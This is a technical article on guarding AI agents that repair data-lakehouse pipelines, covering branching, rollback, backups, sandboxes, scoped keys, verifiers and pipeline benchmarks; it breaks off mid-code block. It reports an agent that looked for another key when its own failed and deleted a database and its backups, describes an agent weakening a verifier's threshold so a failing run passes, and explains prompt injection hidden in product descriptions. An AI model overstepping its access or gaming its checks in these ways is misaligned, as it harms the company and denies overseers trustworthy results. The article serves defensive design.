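1. Wednesday's run writes £800 to `daily_revenue` on its temporary branch and crashes. The branch stays open.
2. Another agent, which has the job of building a table of top sellers, starts its own branch from the failed run's last commit.
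3. That agent's run creates `top_sellers` without an error.
4. The agent merges its branch into `main`. The merge takes over every snapshot that `main` lacks, which includes the £800 version of `daily_revenue` as well as `top_sellers`.

`main` now has revenue of £800 with a charge and an invoice of £100, which the temporary branch was supposed to prevent. The person who started Wednesday's run never meant to publish it, and the second agent may have no indication that it did so.

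This could plausibly happen on the real platform. According to Bauplan's documentation, users can read one another's branches. If read access is enough to create a new branch from another user's branch, step 2 needs no special permission. `main` is protected by default and receives changes through merges, according to the same documentation, but this protection does not help here because the bad snapshot arrives through a merge. A reviewer might catch it by asking why a request for `top_sellers` also changes `daily_revenue`.

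The obvious fix is to hide the branches of failed runs, as Postgres hides the changes of a failed transaction. Sheng and colleagues hesitate because an agent can reuse the work in those branches. If the first table took two hours to compute and only the second step was faulty, an agent could branch from the failed run, correct the second step and continue. If the branch were hidden, the agent would have to recompute the first table.

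A narrower rule might keep most of that saving. The platform could let anyone branch from a failed run but refuse the merge until the new branch had rebuilt every remaining table in the failed run's plan. This would block the merge from the agent that only added `top_sellers`, while still allowing one from an agent that resumed the pipeline. Sheng and colleagues leave the choice of remedy to future work.

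The counterexample is solid evidence about the design, because a single permitted sequence that reaches a bad state shows that the rules allow it. A search that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence, because a problem may appear only in a larger case than the ones Alloy checked. For this reason, the bytes.zone tutorial *Modeling Git Internals in Alloy, Part 1* warns readers against claiming to have proved something with Alloy.

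The model also assumes that Iceberg's single-table updates work correctly, and it describes the intended rules, which Bauplan's code might not follow exactly. As the paper describes it, `createTable` makes a new snapshot only when the branch doesn't have the table yet, whereas a nightly pipeline mostly replaces existing tables. Sheng and colleagues say that their simplified treatment of writes loses no generality. The model doesn't represent the values in a table, so it can't show whether an agent's query is correct.

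The lakehouse's designers call it "(almost) *correct-by-design*", and they have yet to model how far concurrent runs can interfere. Suppose one agent converts `daily_revenue` from pounds to pence while another, working from an older commit, builds a bonus table with code that treats `daily_revenue` as pounds. The agents have changed different tables, so both merges may succeed without a conflict. If they do, the bonuses will be a hundred times too high the next time the pipeline runs.

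### Rolling back a bad merge

GitLake's `revert_table` command takes a table name, an earlier commit and a branch, and puts the table's old snapshot back on that branch. Databricks has a similar command, `RESTORE`, which adds the old contents as a new version and leaves the existing history unchanged, according to mbvyn's *Understanding Databricks*. Engineers can therefore still study the bad version, and they can undo the rollback if they restored the wrong table.

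Returning the whole catalogue to an earlier commit keeps the tables consistent but discards every later change, including the good ones. Reverting a single table preserves later changes to the others, but it can recreate the half-published pipeline. For example, if `daily_revenue` is reverted and `charges` is not, the commission no longer matches the revenue.

A rollback has to revert the code along with the data, or the next nightly run will write the wrong figures again. Bauplan helps by recording the commit each run started from and a copy of the code.

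Suppose the renamed column from the earlier example has stopped the pipeline, and an agent merges its repair at 02:00 on Wednesday. The new query correctly reads `order_total`, but it joins `orders` to `refunds` too early, so it counts an order once for each of its refunds. A seller who owes £8 is charged £18 and complains at 09:00. By then, `main` has newer commits.

| Time | Commit | State of `main` or change to it |
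| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 02:00 | A | Last correct versions of the three tables |
| 02:00 | B | The agent's merge, with wrong figures in `daily_revenue`, `charges` and `invoices` |
| 04:00 | C | 300 late orders from Tuesday arrive in `orders` |
| 06:00 | D | A mailing job sends 1,000 invoices and records them in `sent_invoices` |
| 08:00 | E | Support staff enter 12 new refunds in `refunds` |

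Returning the whole catalogue to A would remove the wrong figures, but also the 300 orders, the 12 refunds and the record of which invoices had gone out. If the mailing job relies on that record, it might send all thousand invoices again. A more careful recovery would go as follows:

1. Pause the nightly pipeline and the mailing job.
2. Create a branch from E, revert the three wrong tables on it to their versions in A, and merge it. Because `revert_table` handles one table at a time, doing this directly on `main` would briefly show readers a mixture. The dashboard now has correct figures that lack the most recent sales.
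3. Repair the code. The query from before 02:00 still looks for the column `amount`, so restoring it would only bring back the original crash. Someone has to write a version that reads `order_total` and adds up the refunds before joining them.
4. Run the pipeline on a new branch. It rebuilds the three tables from the current `orders` and `refunds`, so the late orders and the new refunds are included.
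5. Check the results, merge the branch and restart the paused jobs.

The seller still has an invoice for £18. To find out how much the company owes its sellers, an engineer can run the corrected query on `orders` and `refunds` as they stood at commit B, then compare the result with the `invoices` table from B. Using the current source tables would give the wrong answer, because the late orders would also change the totals. If 40 of the 1,000 sellers have the same £10 error on their invoices, the company owes £400. This calculation requires the incorrect version of `invoices`, which is a good reason to keep it during the cleanup.

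### What rollback cannot undo

The company must now write to 40 sellers. If it collected the money automatically at 07:00, it must also pay the money back.

Rollback also doesn't affect anything else that has left the lakehouse, such as customers' names that an agent sent to a hosted model. A spreadsheet that the finance team exported at 08:30 keeps the wrong figures until someone replaces it. People may also have acted on what they read, as the marketing team in anushakovi's account did.

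Rollback can also restore data that should stay deleted. If a company erases a customer's personal details on request at 05:00 and later returns the customer table to its 02:00 version, the details come back and someone has to erase them again.

Some records inside the platform also survive a rollback. Databricks logs lineage, meaning which tables supplied data to which others, while a transaction is in progress, and keeps those entries even if the transaction rolls back. An engineer who uses lineage to find which tables a failed change affected may see links to tables that the change never altered.

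### How long old versions last

Tables can be reverted to past commits only while the old files are kept. Platforms delete old versions after a set time to limit storage costs, and the default periods are short. Tagliabue and Greco's claim that people can "*always*" revert tables this way therefore depends on how long the files are kept.

| Platform | Default period | Longer periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
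| Snowflake Time Travel | 1 day | Up to 90 days on the Enterprise edition |
| Databricks table history | 7 days for data files, 30 days for the log | Adjustable for each table |

Suppose the bad merge happens on Snowflake at 02:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday. By then, 79 hours later, the last correct version is well outside the default retention period. According to Snowflake's tutorial, users can't extend that period retroactively. Even the 90-day maximum can be too short. In Kothari's example, a wrong revenue table goes unnoticed for a quarter, which can last 92 days.

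When Time Travel ends, the data moves to Fail-safe, which Espresso AI's *Snowflake Time Travel and Fail-safe Storage Cost* describes as a further seven-day recovery period. Customers cannot query or restore data in Fail-safe themselves.

Restoring an earlier version of a Databricks table requires both the log entry that describes it and the data files that contain it, according to Databricks. The log lasts 30 days by default, but the cleanup command `VACUUM` removes files that no version from the past seven days uses, according to Microsoft's documentation for Databricks on Azure. A version from three weeks ago may therefore appear in the table's history although its data is gone. Databricks' *Work with table history* advises users to count on only seven days unless they have lengthened both periods, and not to use table history as a long-term backup. Databricks changed its retention behaviour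 in 2026, according to mbvyn, so older advice may no longer apply.

An agent with broad permissions can make these periods even shorter. Snowflake allows a table's retention period to be changed at any time, even to zero, and an agent told to cut storage costs might reasonably begin by reducing it. Account administrators can guard against this by setting a minimum for the whole account. On Databricks, administrators can instead withhold permission to change retention settings or run `VACUUM`.

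### Backups that an agent cannot delete

The PocketOS agent's token could delete both the database and the customer's access to its backups. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues more generally that agents need broad authority to do useful work, so backups in the same account and under the same roles are a poor last resort. Snowflake is promoting a product, but the PocketOS case supports its argument.

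Snowflake's release note *Dec 10, 2025* (2025) announced write-once backups for general use. Each backup preserves a table, schema or database in a form that nobody can modify. To create one, the platform adds pointers to the existing files instead of copying data, and it keeps those files for as long as an unexpired backup refers to them. Customers can keep backups for up to ten years.

Snowflake's article claims that no user, role or agent can delete such a backup, not even the account administrator. But according to the company's documentation, *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage*, this protection requires a retention lock, which is optional. A user with the right permissions can delete an unlocked backup before it expires. Once the lock is applied, no role can delete the backup or make it expire sooner, and Snowflake's support staff cannot remove the lock. The exception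 is the deletion of a customer's entire organisation, which requires Snowflake's involvement.

A legal hold also prevents deletion, but a privileged user can remove it, so it cannot replace a retention lock if an agent might obtain that user's permissions.

If an agent places a ten-year lock that nobody can remove on daily backups of a large, fast-changing database, the company must pay to store them until they expire. By default, only administrators can apply a lock. They can delegate the right, but there is little reason to give it to a pipeline agent.

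Scheduled backups run at most once an hour, so a restored table may lack up to an hour of changes even on the most frequent schedule. The restored table has a new name, and someone has to copy its contents into the original. Restoring leaves scheduled tasks suspended and does not recover lineage. The backups are in the same cloud region as the original data, so protecting against the loss of that region also requires replication.

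The most serious gap for a lakehouse is that Snowflake's backups include Iceberg tables only if they use Snowflake's own storage on Amazon's cloud. The backups exclude Iceberg tables that are in customer-managed storage or rely on an outside catalogue. Many companies choose a lakehouse so they can keep open-format files in their own storage, and they need to arrange write-once protection for those files separately. Microsoft offers time-based locks and legal holds for long-term backups of Azure SQL Database. These would suit an application database like the ones in the incident reports, but not a lakehouse's files.

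## System designs: isolated execution and automatic checks before publication

A data branch keeps an agent's writes out of production, but it does not limit which programs the agent runs, which websites it contacts or which customer records it reads. It also does not ensure that the new figures are right. Designers of lakehouses for agents use a sandbox to restrict what the agent's code can do and automatic checks to test the figures before the merge.

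### What a sandbox has to isolate

An agent can write arbitrary Python code in a pipeline. If that code shares a machine with other jobs, it may be able to read their files, so each step needs its own process and file system. With a network connection, the code could send the `orders` table to an outside server. Any package it installs runs with the same permissions as the code itself, and the agent can use any credential the code finds, just as the credential's owner can. The agent's writes also have to go to a branch.

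On Bauplan, each step runs in a separate container with no access to the public internet. The steps don't need a connection because, as Tagliabue and colleagues describe it, each one is a function that receives tables and returns a table, while the platform does the reading and writing. In a more conventional pipeline, the function opens files in cloud storage itself, so it needs both a key to the storage and a network route to it. Bauplan's functions have neither, and the platform can check every read against the user's permissions. This design is somewhat less flexible. For example, a step that looks up exchange rates on a website would fail, so the team would have to load the rates into a table with a separate job.

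Tagliabue and colleagues consider packages the only major route of attack that remains. Each function declares its packages in a line above the code, and the platform can compare that line with an allow-list before it runs anything. The list should specify versions as well as names, because an attacker may publish a malicious release of a trusted package. But a list that permits only one version of each package will also block repairs that change a package's version.

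Tagliabue and Greco's claim covers the pipeline's functions but not the agent that writes them. In their prototype, the agent ran on smolagents, a framework in which a model acts by writing Python, and used models from outside providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Any rows the agent queried while debugging therefore went to one of those providers. The Python that drives the agent also needs a sandbox, separate from the one for the pipeline's functions.

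Another difficulty is that an agent's work leaves traces in several places at once. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that inspects a database schema from Python and then tries alternatives. Branching only the database leaves Python with an outdated copy of the schema in memory, while branching only the Python process lets trial updates from one attempt leak into the next. The group at Columbia University is building a tool that saves the database and the Python process together. In preliminary tests, it saved a file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, while a container took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB.

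Outside services are harder to isolate, because a sent email can't be undone. An agent testing a fix to the marketplace's mailing job on a branch could send a thousand real invoices. Cutting off the network prevents this, but then the test needs a simulated mail server. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their test environments had been less isolated than they intended.

### Credentials for one task

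The PocketOS agent found a token that worked for every operation on the account. A safer credential would permit only what one repair requires. Bauplan attaches permissions to API keys through roles, and an engineer could use such a system to give the agent that repairs the renamed column a key like this:

| Operation | Permitted? |
| --- | --- |
| Read `orders`, `refunds`, `daily_revenue` and the failed run's log | Yes |
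| Read customers' names and addresses | No |
| Create a branch and run the pipeline on it | Yes |
| Merge the branch into `main` | No |
| Change permissions, retention periods or the verifier | No |

Ideally the key would also expire after a few hours, so that a copy left in a file soon stops working. Tagliabue and Greco point out that if an agent lacks permission to merge, its work can reach production only after a person has reviewed it.

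Narrow keys will sometimes block a legitimate repair, for instance when the fault is in a table the key doesn't cover. The agent should then stop and ask. The PocketOS agent instead looked for another key when its credentials failed, so the sandbox shouldn't contain any other keys.

### Which data the agent tests on

A team can let the agent work on a branch of the production data, a masked copy with identifying details replaced, or synthetic data generated by a program.

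| Test data | Fidelity | Privacy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production data, with writes on a branch | The same rows the live job reads | The agent, and any hosted model, sees every real record it queries | Almost no extra storage, but full-size runs need full-size computing |
| Masked copy | Good for amounts and row counts, worse for the masked fields | Better, though a date and an exact amount may still identify an order | Storage, plus a job that masks and refreshes the copy |
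| Synthetic data | Limited to the cases its author thought of | Best, if the generator used no real records | Little storage, but engineers must design and maintain it |

A test on synthetic data can miss the faulty join that counts an order once for each of its refunds. If the synthetic data has at most one refund per order, the test passes, because a £100 order with a £20 refund comes to £80 under both the right query and the wrong one. Production data contains orders with two refunds, so a comparison of totals would show the error. A masked copy would too, provided the masking gives each order number the same substitute in both tables.

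Sheng and colleagues favour production data because a query can work in development and fail in production, where the values differ. They add that regular copying is expensive and leaves the copy out of date between refreshes. Their argument is sound, although they have a branching platform to promote. For most repairs, the best choice is probably a branch of production data without irrelevant personal columns, such as delivery addresses.

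### From proof-carrying code to the verifier

The idea behind the verifier comes from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered how a kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an untrusted source. Their solution, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory a program may touch.
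2. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Necula and Lee tested this approach on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further checks. Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the advantage for the host is being able to establish with certainty that a program is safe without trusting its author or consulting anyone else.

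Tagliabue and Greco adapt the version of the scheme that Necula and Lee wrote in 1998 for an earlier kind of software agent. The lakehouse owner takes the place of the kernel, and the AI agent takes the place of the program's author. The agent supplies the tables on its branch as evidence instead of a proof, and the verifier is a function that takes a branch and returns true or false. In the workflow of Tagliabue and colleagues, the engineer who assigns the repair also writes the verifier and registers it with the platform. The platform runs it as a first check, and the engineer then decides whether to merge.

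A verifier gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof because it checks only the tables from one run, whereas a proof covers every input the program could receive. A rule about memory can also be stated completely, but a complete rule for a correct revenue figure would have to repeat the whole calculation that the pipeline performs. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that their verifiers have less to do with formal properties than with the business context of a table. Even so, they answer the question of whether agents can push silent bugs to production with "No (as in, no more than humans can)". They present no comparison of agents with human engineers, so the claim in brackets is an expectation.

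Tagliabue and Greco's demonstration, presented at a workshop of the IEEE Big Data conference, consists of one scenario, the NumPy version conflict described earlier. They report that models varied greatly in success rate, amount of text processed and number of tool calls. The scenario is favourable for a verifier because a version conflict crashes the job and the repair leaves the business calculation alone, so there is little opportunity for a plausible wrong answer. The demonstration shows that an agent can carry out such a repair inside these controls, but it doesn't establish how often an agent would succeed or how often a verifier would stop a bad repair.

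### A verifier for `daily_revenue`

For the marketplace, an engineer might begin with three checks on the night's results. Each seller should appear once, the number of rows should be close to normal, and total revenue should equal orders minus refunds. In simplified Python:

```python
def verify(branch, production, day):
    rows    = read(branch, "daily_revenue", day)
    orders  = total(production, "orders", day)
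    refunds = total(production, "refunds", day)
    usual   = average_row_count(production, "daily_revenue", weeks=4)

    unique     = len(rows) == len({r.seller_id for r in rows})
    in_band    = 0.8 * usual <= len(rows) <= 1.2 * usual
    reconciled = abs(sum(r.revenue for r in rows) - (orders - refunds)) < 0.01

    return unique and in_band and reconciled
```

Suppose 1,000 sellers took orders worth £100,000 before tax on Tuesday, and refunds came to £5,000. The usual number of rows is 980. After the column `amount` has become `order_total`, the verifier would judge possible repairs as follows:

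| Repair | Rows | Revenue in the table | Orders minus refunds, as the verifier computes it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1,000 | £95,000 | £95,000 | Accepts |
| Faulty join that counts 50 orders of £100 twice | 1,000 | £100,000 | £95,000 | Rejects |
| Missing amounts treated as zero | 1,000 | −£5,000 | £95,000 | Rejects |
| `order_total` includes 20% tax | 1,000 | £115,000 | £115,000 | Accepts |

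The last repair is wrong and would make the marketplace charge £11,500 in commission when £9,500 is due. The verifier accepts this repair because the verifier also reads `orders`. When the column was renamed, the old verifier stopped working too, and someone pointed it at `order_total` without asking about tax, so it now compares the wrong figure with itself.

A check catches this kind of mistake only if it uses information that the pipeline doesn't. One such check runs the repaired code on a day the company has already billed. If last Tuesday's published revenue was £93,000 and the repaired code computes £111,600 for the same day, someone should investigate. This check works only if the shop has filled in `order_total` for old orders. Another check compares the total with the payment company's statement.

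A narrower row-count band catches more missing data but also rejects more correct tables. With a band of 20% either way, the verifier would reject the table on a night when 23% of the rows were missing, a loss that the 30% limit in anushakovi's pipeline let through. It would also reject a correct table after an unusually busy sale.

### Data contracts

A platform can catch some errors before a table is finished. Sheng and colleagues let each pipeline step declare a data contract, which lists the columns the step receives and produces, the type of each column, and whether it may contain empty values. Bauplan checks these contracts at three points. While someone is writing the code, an ordinary type checker can flag mismatches. Before the run starts, the platform checks that neighbouring steps fit together and that the source tables have the expected columns. After a step runs, the process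 that ran it checks the actual data before storing it.

If the nightly job's contract says that `orders` has a column `amount`, the second check finds the renamed column before the job uses any computing time. Only the third check finds empty values in a column that forbids them, because the platform has to look at the data. Sheng and colleagues also describe a column that changes from whole numbers to decimals. The SQL step that sums the column still works, but a later Python step that expects whole numbers breaks. A contract requires the author to write the conversion explicitly.

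Of all these checks, contracts are the closest to proof-carrying code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that when the property to prove is that every value has the right type, the proof can be a set of type annotations and the proof checker can be a type checker. Sheng and colleagues think their platform could sometimes go further and prove, without running a SQL step, that a column with no empty values will still have none after it.

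But a column's type captures little of what its values mean. A sample contract in *Not Your Usual Type(s)* specifies that ticket fares are in British pounds, but only in the documentation. The declared type is a decimal number, so fares in pence would also satisfy the contract. Similarly, replacing missing amounts with zeros would satisfy a rule against empty values. In another example from the paper, two tables have a column for ticket class, but only one has been filtered to first and second class. A join that confuses the two columns produces a table that looks correct. Contracts help somewhat here because they can record which earlier column each column came from.

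Sheng and colleagues give no count of pipeline failures before and after they introduced contracts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

An agent told to make a failing run pass can repair the pipeline or weaken the check. If the row count is 23% too low, changing the verifier's threshold from `0.8` to `0.7` removes the error, and a model may well make that edit with no intent to deceive, as a reasonable adjustment to an overly strict test. The verifier and its limits should therefore be stored where the agent's key can't write, and the platform should run the verifier with a separate key.

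The data that the verifier relies on needs the same protection. If the agent deleted the rows that cause a crash from `orders` on its branch, and the verifier read `orders` from that branch, the totals would match despite the missing rows. The function above therefore reads orders and refunds from production. The verifier should also reject a branch that changes any table outside the repair, because otherwise the merge would publish the shortened `orders` table along with the new revenue.

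Contracts are more exposed to edits by the agent, because Bauplan's design aims to keep them beside the code that produces each table, and a coding agent writes and submits that code. An agent that gets an error about empty values could edit the contract to permit them. Keeping contracts and code together is convenient for documentation, but a team that relies on contracts as a control should require a person to approve any change to the contracts for published tables.

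### Data flow control

A check on finished tables may not be able to tell which source rows a result came from. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, a paper written with Eugene Wu at Columbia University, proposes rules about exactly that. The main example is an agent that prepares a tax return by reading a table of receipts and filling in a table of business expenses. US tax law generally limits the deduction for a meal to 50% of its cost. The corresponding policy has four parts:

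- *Source:* the table `Receipts`.
- *Sink:* the table `Expenses`.
- *Constraint:* the business share of an expense is at most 50%, or the receipt behind it is not for a meal.
- *On failure:* remove the row.

If the agent tries to deduct all of an $80 dinner, the database leaves that row out. Access permissions can't enforce this, because the agent is allowed to read receipts and write expenses. An ordinary constraint on `Expenses` can't either if the category appears only in `Receipts`. A second policy cancels the whole query unless every expense comes from a receipt with the same identifier, which stops the agent from inventing a purchase.

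The rules use provenance, a record of the input rows that contributed to each output row. Suppose a query joins a row t₁ to two rows s₁ and s₂ and adds up the results. The provenance of the sum is t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂, where multiplication stands for a join and addition for combining rows. A database may add up s₁ and s₂ first for speed, which gives the equivalent expression t₁·(s₁ + s₂). The first expression contains four row references and the second contains three, so a rule that allowed at most three would reject or accept the same query depending on how the database ran it. Summers avoids this by multiplying out the expression and applying the rules to the resulting list of combinations, here t₁s₁ and t₁s₂, which is the same for both expressions.

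Recording full provenance is slow. Summers's system, Passant, instead rewrites each query so that it also computes what the policy needs. In tests on the database DuckDB with TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries on sales data, Passant added less than 10% to the running time of every query but one. That query contained a kind of subquery that Passant has to convert into an inner join, which keeps only matching rows. An older method that records provenance made some of the queries 20 to 750 times slower. Across five database systems, Passant's average overhead was close to zero. The policy in these tests was very simple and removed no rows, which Summers expects to cause the most overhead for a policy of this kind. Large numbers of similar policies also add little overhead. If a million users each set a minimum group size for statistics that include their data, the database only has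 to enforce the largest.

Passant covers only single SQL queries in which extra input rows can never make an output row disappear. A list of sellers with no orders today doesn't qualify, because a new order could remove a seller from it. Tracking also ends when data passes into a Python step. *Environment Steering* (2026) confirms that data flow control was not designed for agents that take many steps or use tools with side effects. Ang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that asks for a department's total travel costs and then for the same total without one employee. Each query satisfies a rule that only totals may leave the database, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals what the employee spent. The Columbia group had already described extending data flow control to whole workflows as a research agenda in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025).

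For the marketplace, a policy could require each commission to come from a revenue row for the same seller. Neither this policy nor any other rule about which rows contribute would catch the faulty join, because the correct query, which gives £80, and the wrong one, which gives £180, use the same order and the same two refunds.

### Language models as judges of policy

A simpler-looking alternative is to ask a language model whether a query breaks a rule. Ang and colleagues at Columbia tested this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 TPC-H queries. The models received the query, the first 100 rows of its result and rules such as a limit on the average quantity. Ang and colleagues reported an F1 score of only 0.4 for the models.

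F1 combines precision (P), the share of the queries a judge flags that are real violations, and recall (R), the share of real violations that it flags. The score is 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 for a perfect judge. Very different judges can score 0.4. Suppose 5 out of 20 queries break a rule. A judge that flags all 20 has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4, but it would block all legitimate work. A judge that flags 5 queries and is right about 2 of them has a precision and a recall of 0.4, so it also scores 0.4, but it would let three violations through.

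The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the rules concerned the source rows behind each result, which the database could read and the models could not. Nobody can work out the average quantity from a result that contains only totals, so a newer model would face the same obstacle.

Summers, however, gave GPT-5.2 the information it needed in the prompt and had it judge 1,000 updates to records that could move between three states only in certain ways. The model blocked every illegal update, 30% of the total, and allowed every legal one. The equivalent database rule also made no errors and was about a hundred times faster, so there is little reason to use a model for a rule this precise.

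A model is more useful where a rule depends on the meaning of text. If users type their own categories on their receipts, a policy can use a model to decide whether "client steakhouse" is a meal. The database still enforces the 50% limit, so the model may misclassify the receipt but can't change the limit.

### Instructions hidden in logs and tables

A pipeline agent reads some text written by people outside the company, such as sellers' product descriptions and customers' reasons for refunds, and error logs may quote either. The model receives this text along with the engineer's instructions and may follow a sentence that someone has planted in it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Summers gives the example of a merchant who hides an instruction in a product description so that agents will misreport competitors' prices.

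Data flow control can keep rows from untrusted sources out of any query result that will go into a prompt. This only partly protects an agent that repairs pipelines, because the agent often has to read the row that crashed the job, even if that row came from an untrusted source.

The other controls limit what a misled agent can do. Its code has no network connection, so it can't send `orders` to an outsider, and the agent has no permission to merge, so it can't publish anything itself. The agent can still make a harmful edit on its branch. A planted instruction might lead it to move £500 of revenue from one seller to another, which would leave the day's total at £95,000. The verifier above would accept that table. It would have to reconcile each seller's revenue separately to catch the change.

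## Benchmark experiments: how often agent-built pipelines are wrong and which tests notice

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare agents on the same work. On benchmarks for data pipelines, agents have scored from 1% to 100%. Better models and easier tasks explain part of that range, but scores also depend heavily on how the benchmark tests a finished pipeline. The usual method is a single-run test, which runs the pipeline once on fixed input and compares the output with an expected table.

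### ELT-Bench and its corrected scores

Jin, Zhu and Kang released ELT-Bench in 2025. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent copies data from sources such as databases and files into a warehouse, then writes SQL that turns the raw data into finished tables. The loading score is the share of tasks in which all the source data arrives correctly. The transformation score is the share of the 203 finished tables that are right, and a table counts as wrong if any column is wrong.

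In early tests, the agent framework SWE-Agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored only 37% on loading and 1% on transformation. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same framework and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The loading score rose to 96% and the transformation score to 22.66%, or 46 tables.

They then looked into the remaining failures. The 81 tasks that had produced tables but failed the comparison contained 660 mismatched columns. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a query that would reproduce the expected values, and an engineer reviewed its report. They attributed 442 mismatches to the agent and 218 to the benchmark:

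- In 156 columns, the agent's values were right but in a different form. For Aruba's growth rate, the agent gave 0.0441 where the benchmark expected 4.41.
- In 32 columns, the description was ambiguous. A football team's wins "in the 2010 season" could mean the season that began in 2009 or the one that began in 2010.
- In 30 columns, no reasonable query gave the expected values. The "most influential" users of one website turned out to be those with a reputation score of exactly 995, although other users had more than 87,000.

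Zanoli and colleagues made the scoring script accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 unusable columns. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they think agents should be able to handle them. The same agent's transformation score rose to 32.51% (66 tables). A second agent, built on another framework, also reached 32.51%, up from 20.20%, so the corrections don't seem to favour the agent whose mistakes prompted them.

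The corrected score is still low partly because the rule is strict. The first agent matched 1,854 columns, about three-quarters of the total. That figure may be more relevant for a dashboard that plots one column, but a bill is wrong if any column it depends on is wrong. The agent's own mistakes included 157 columns with the wrong type of join and 221 with other faulty logic. All of these were in tables the agent had successfully produced, so watching for crashes would not have revealed them.

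Claims of improvement on ELT-Bench can rest on very few tasks. In *kRAIG*, Siva, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report a threefold improvement in loading for an agent developed at Cisco, based on eight tasks they had adapted to their system. Their agent loaded the data in six tasks and a rival in two, but the rival also loaded the data in six after they improved its instructions.

### DataClawEval: scores, cost and stability

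*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 tasks based on production code. The tasks covered the query engines PySpark, HiveSQL, MySQL, Presto/Trino and FlinkSQL. The researchers, mostly at Tencent, had the code but not the original requests or data, so they used a language model to infer a request from each program and invent input tables, which experts then checked.

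GPT 5.5 had the best overall score, 74.9 out of 100. This doesn't mean that it got three-quarters of the pipelines right. For most tasks the formula is

score = 0.7 × result + 0.3 × process,

where the process score rewards an agent for inspecting the data first, avoiding needless retries and checking its own output. An agent with perfect tables and a process score of 16 would get 74.8, as would one with a perfect process score and a result score of 64. The result score also gives partial credit. In one MySQL task, 30 of its 100 points are for running successfully and creating the right columns, and 40 are for the numbers.

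The top six models scored within two points of each other, and the main comparison used only one run per task. When Meng and colleagues ran four of the models three times, even the steadiest model's best and worst scores differed by 12.6 points. Tencent's Hy3 solved 75.5% of the tasks at least once but only 49.0% all three times. The ranking of the top six therefore means little, and a single successful trial is weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again.

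Models that used more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, did not tend to score higher. GPT 5.5 used about 300,000 per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used 974,000 and scored 73.3. GPT 5.3 Codex used the fewest, 271,000, and scored only 66.4. These figures compare different models, so they don't show that a company could limit one model's tokens without getting worse results.

Time limits also affected the ranking. GLM 5.2 ran out of time in 22 of its 100 runs, and those 22 scored zero. Its average over the other 78 was 82.1, the highest of any model, but this comparison favors GLM 5.2 if the runs that timed out were on harder tasks.

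Of the 1,600 runs, 292 scored below 50. In 102 of these, the program finished without an error but wrote a wrong table. A language model grading the work would not have found such errors reliably. Meng and colleagues had two models grade Claude Opus 4.8's output by the same criteria, without running the code. The models gave average scores of 82.1 and 84.4, compared with 74.3 from scripts that checked the results. They were especially inaccurate on streaming jobs, where one job that deserved 92 got 17 and another that deserved 17 got about 90.

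### ArrivalBench: running the same pipeline again

A production pipeline has to work on new data every night, often on top of what it stored the night before. Kothari audited nine benchmarks. Seven of them, including ELT-Bench, have tasks that produce such pipelines, but all seven run the finished pipeline only once before scoring it.

In ArrivalBench, an agent writes one script for DuckDB, an analytical database. The script runs once for each batch of new records, and its tables persist between runs. The prompt describes this setup and the single-run test, in which all the records arrive in one batch, but doesn't mention that records may arrive late or twice. If the script fails the test, the agent sees the error or a few wrong rows and tries again, with at most three turns in total. Eleven models each wrote five pipelines for each of the 40 tasks.

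After the agent has finished, Kothari runs its script on the same records under different delivery schedules:

- Some records arrive in a later batch than they should.
- Updates to the same item arrive in the wrong order.
- Some records arrive twice.
- The script crashes partway through and runs again.
- A backfill, which is a reload of past data, resends old records together with some that were missing.
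- A new column appears.

The records are the same under every schedule, so the final table should be too:

final table under any schedule = table recomputed from the complete log of records.

A separate program does the recomputation. Kothari records a wrong table as a silent failure and a crash as an error, whereas a benchmark that scores results only as right or wrong would count both as failures.

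### A payment counted twice

Suppose the marketplace starts calculating revenue from payment events, which a message queue delivers in small batches. Queues such as Kafka are designed to deliver each event at least once, so they may resend one after a fault. On Monday a seller receives three payments: event 1 for £100, event 2 for £50 and event 3 for £30. Leaving refunds aside, revenue is £180 and the 10% commission is £18.

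An agent might write a script that adds each new batch to the existing total:

```sql
INSERT INTO daily_revenue
SELECT seller_id, day, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM payments_batch
GROUP BY seller_id, day
ON CONFLICT (seller_id, day)
DO UPDATE SET revenue = daily_revenue.revenue + excluded.revenue;
```

If the first batch contains events 1 and 2, the script stores £150. If the second batch contains event 2 again and event 3, the script adds £80. `daily_revenue` is then £230, and the seller pays £23 in commission.

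The repaired script stores each event once and recalculates the totals from the stored events:

```sql
INSERT INTO payments_history
SELECT DISTINCT b.event_id, b.seller_id, b.day, b.amount
FROM payments_batch b
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM payments_history h
    WHERE h.event_id = b.event_id);

DELETE FROM daily_revenue;

INSERT INTO daily_revenue
SELECT seller_id, day, SUM(amount)
FROM payments_history
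GROUP BY seller_id, day;
```

The `NOT EXISTS` clause skips events from earlier batches. `DISTINCT` removes duplicates within a batch, which `NOT EXISTS` would miss because neither copy is in the history when the check runs. The repaired script also recovers from a crash between its steps, because the next run skips the events already stored and recalculates the totals.

A replay test runs a script under several schedules and compares each result with the right answer. In simplified Python, with `events` holding the three payments in order:

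```python
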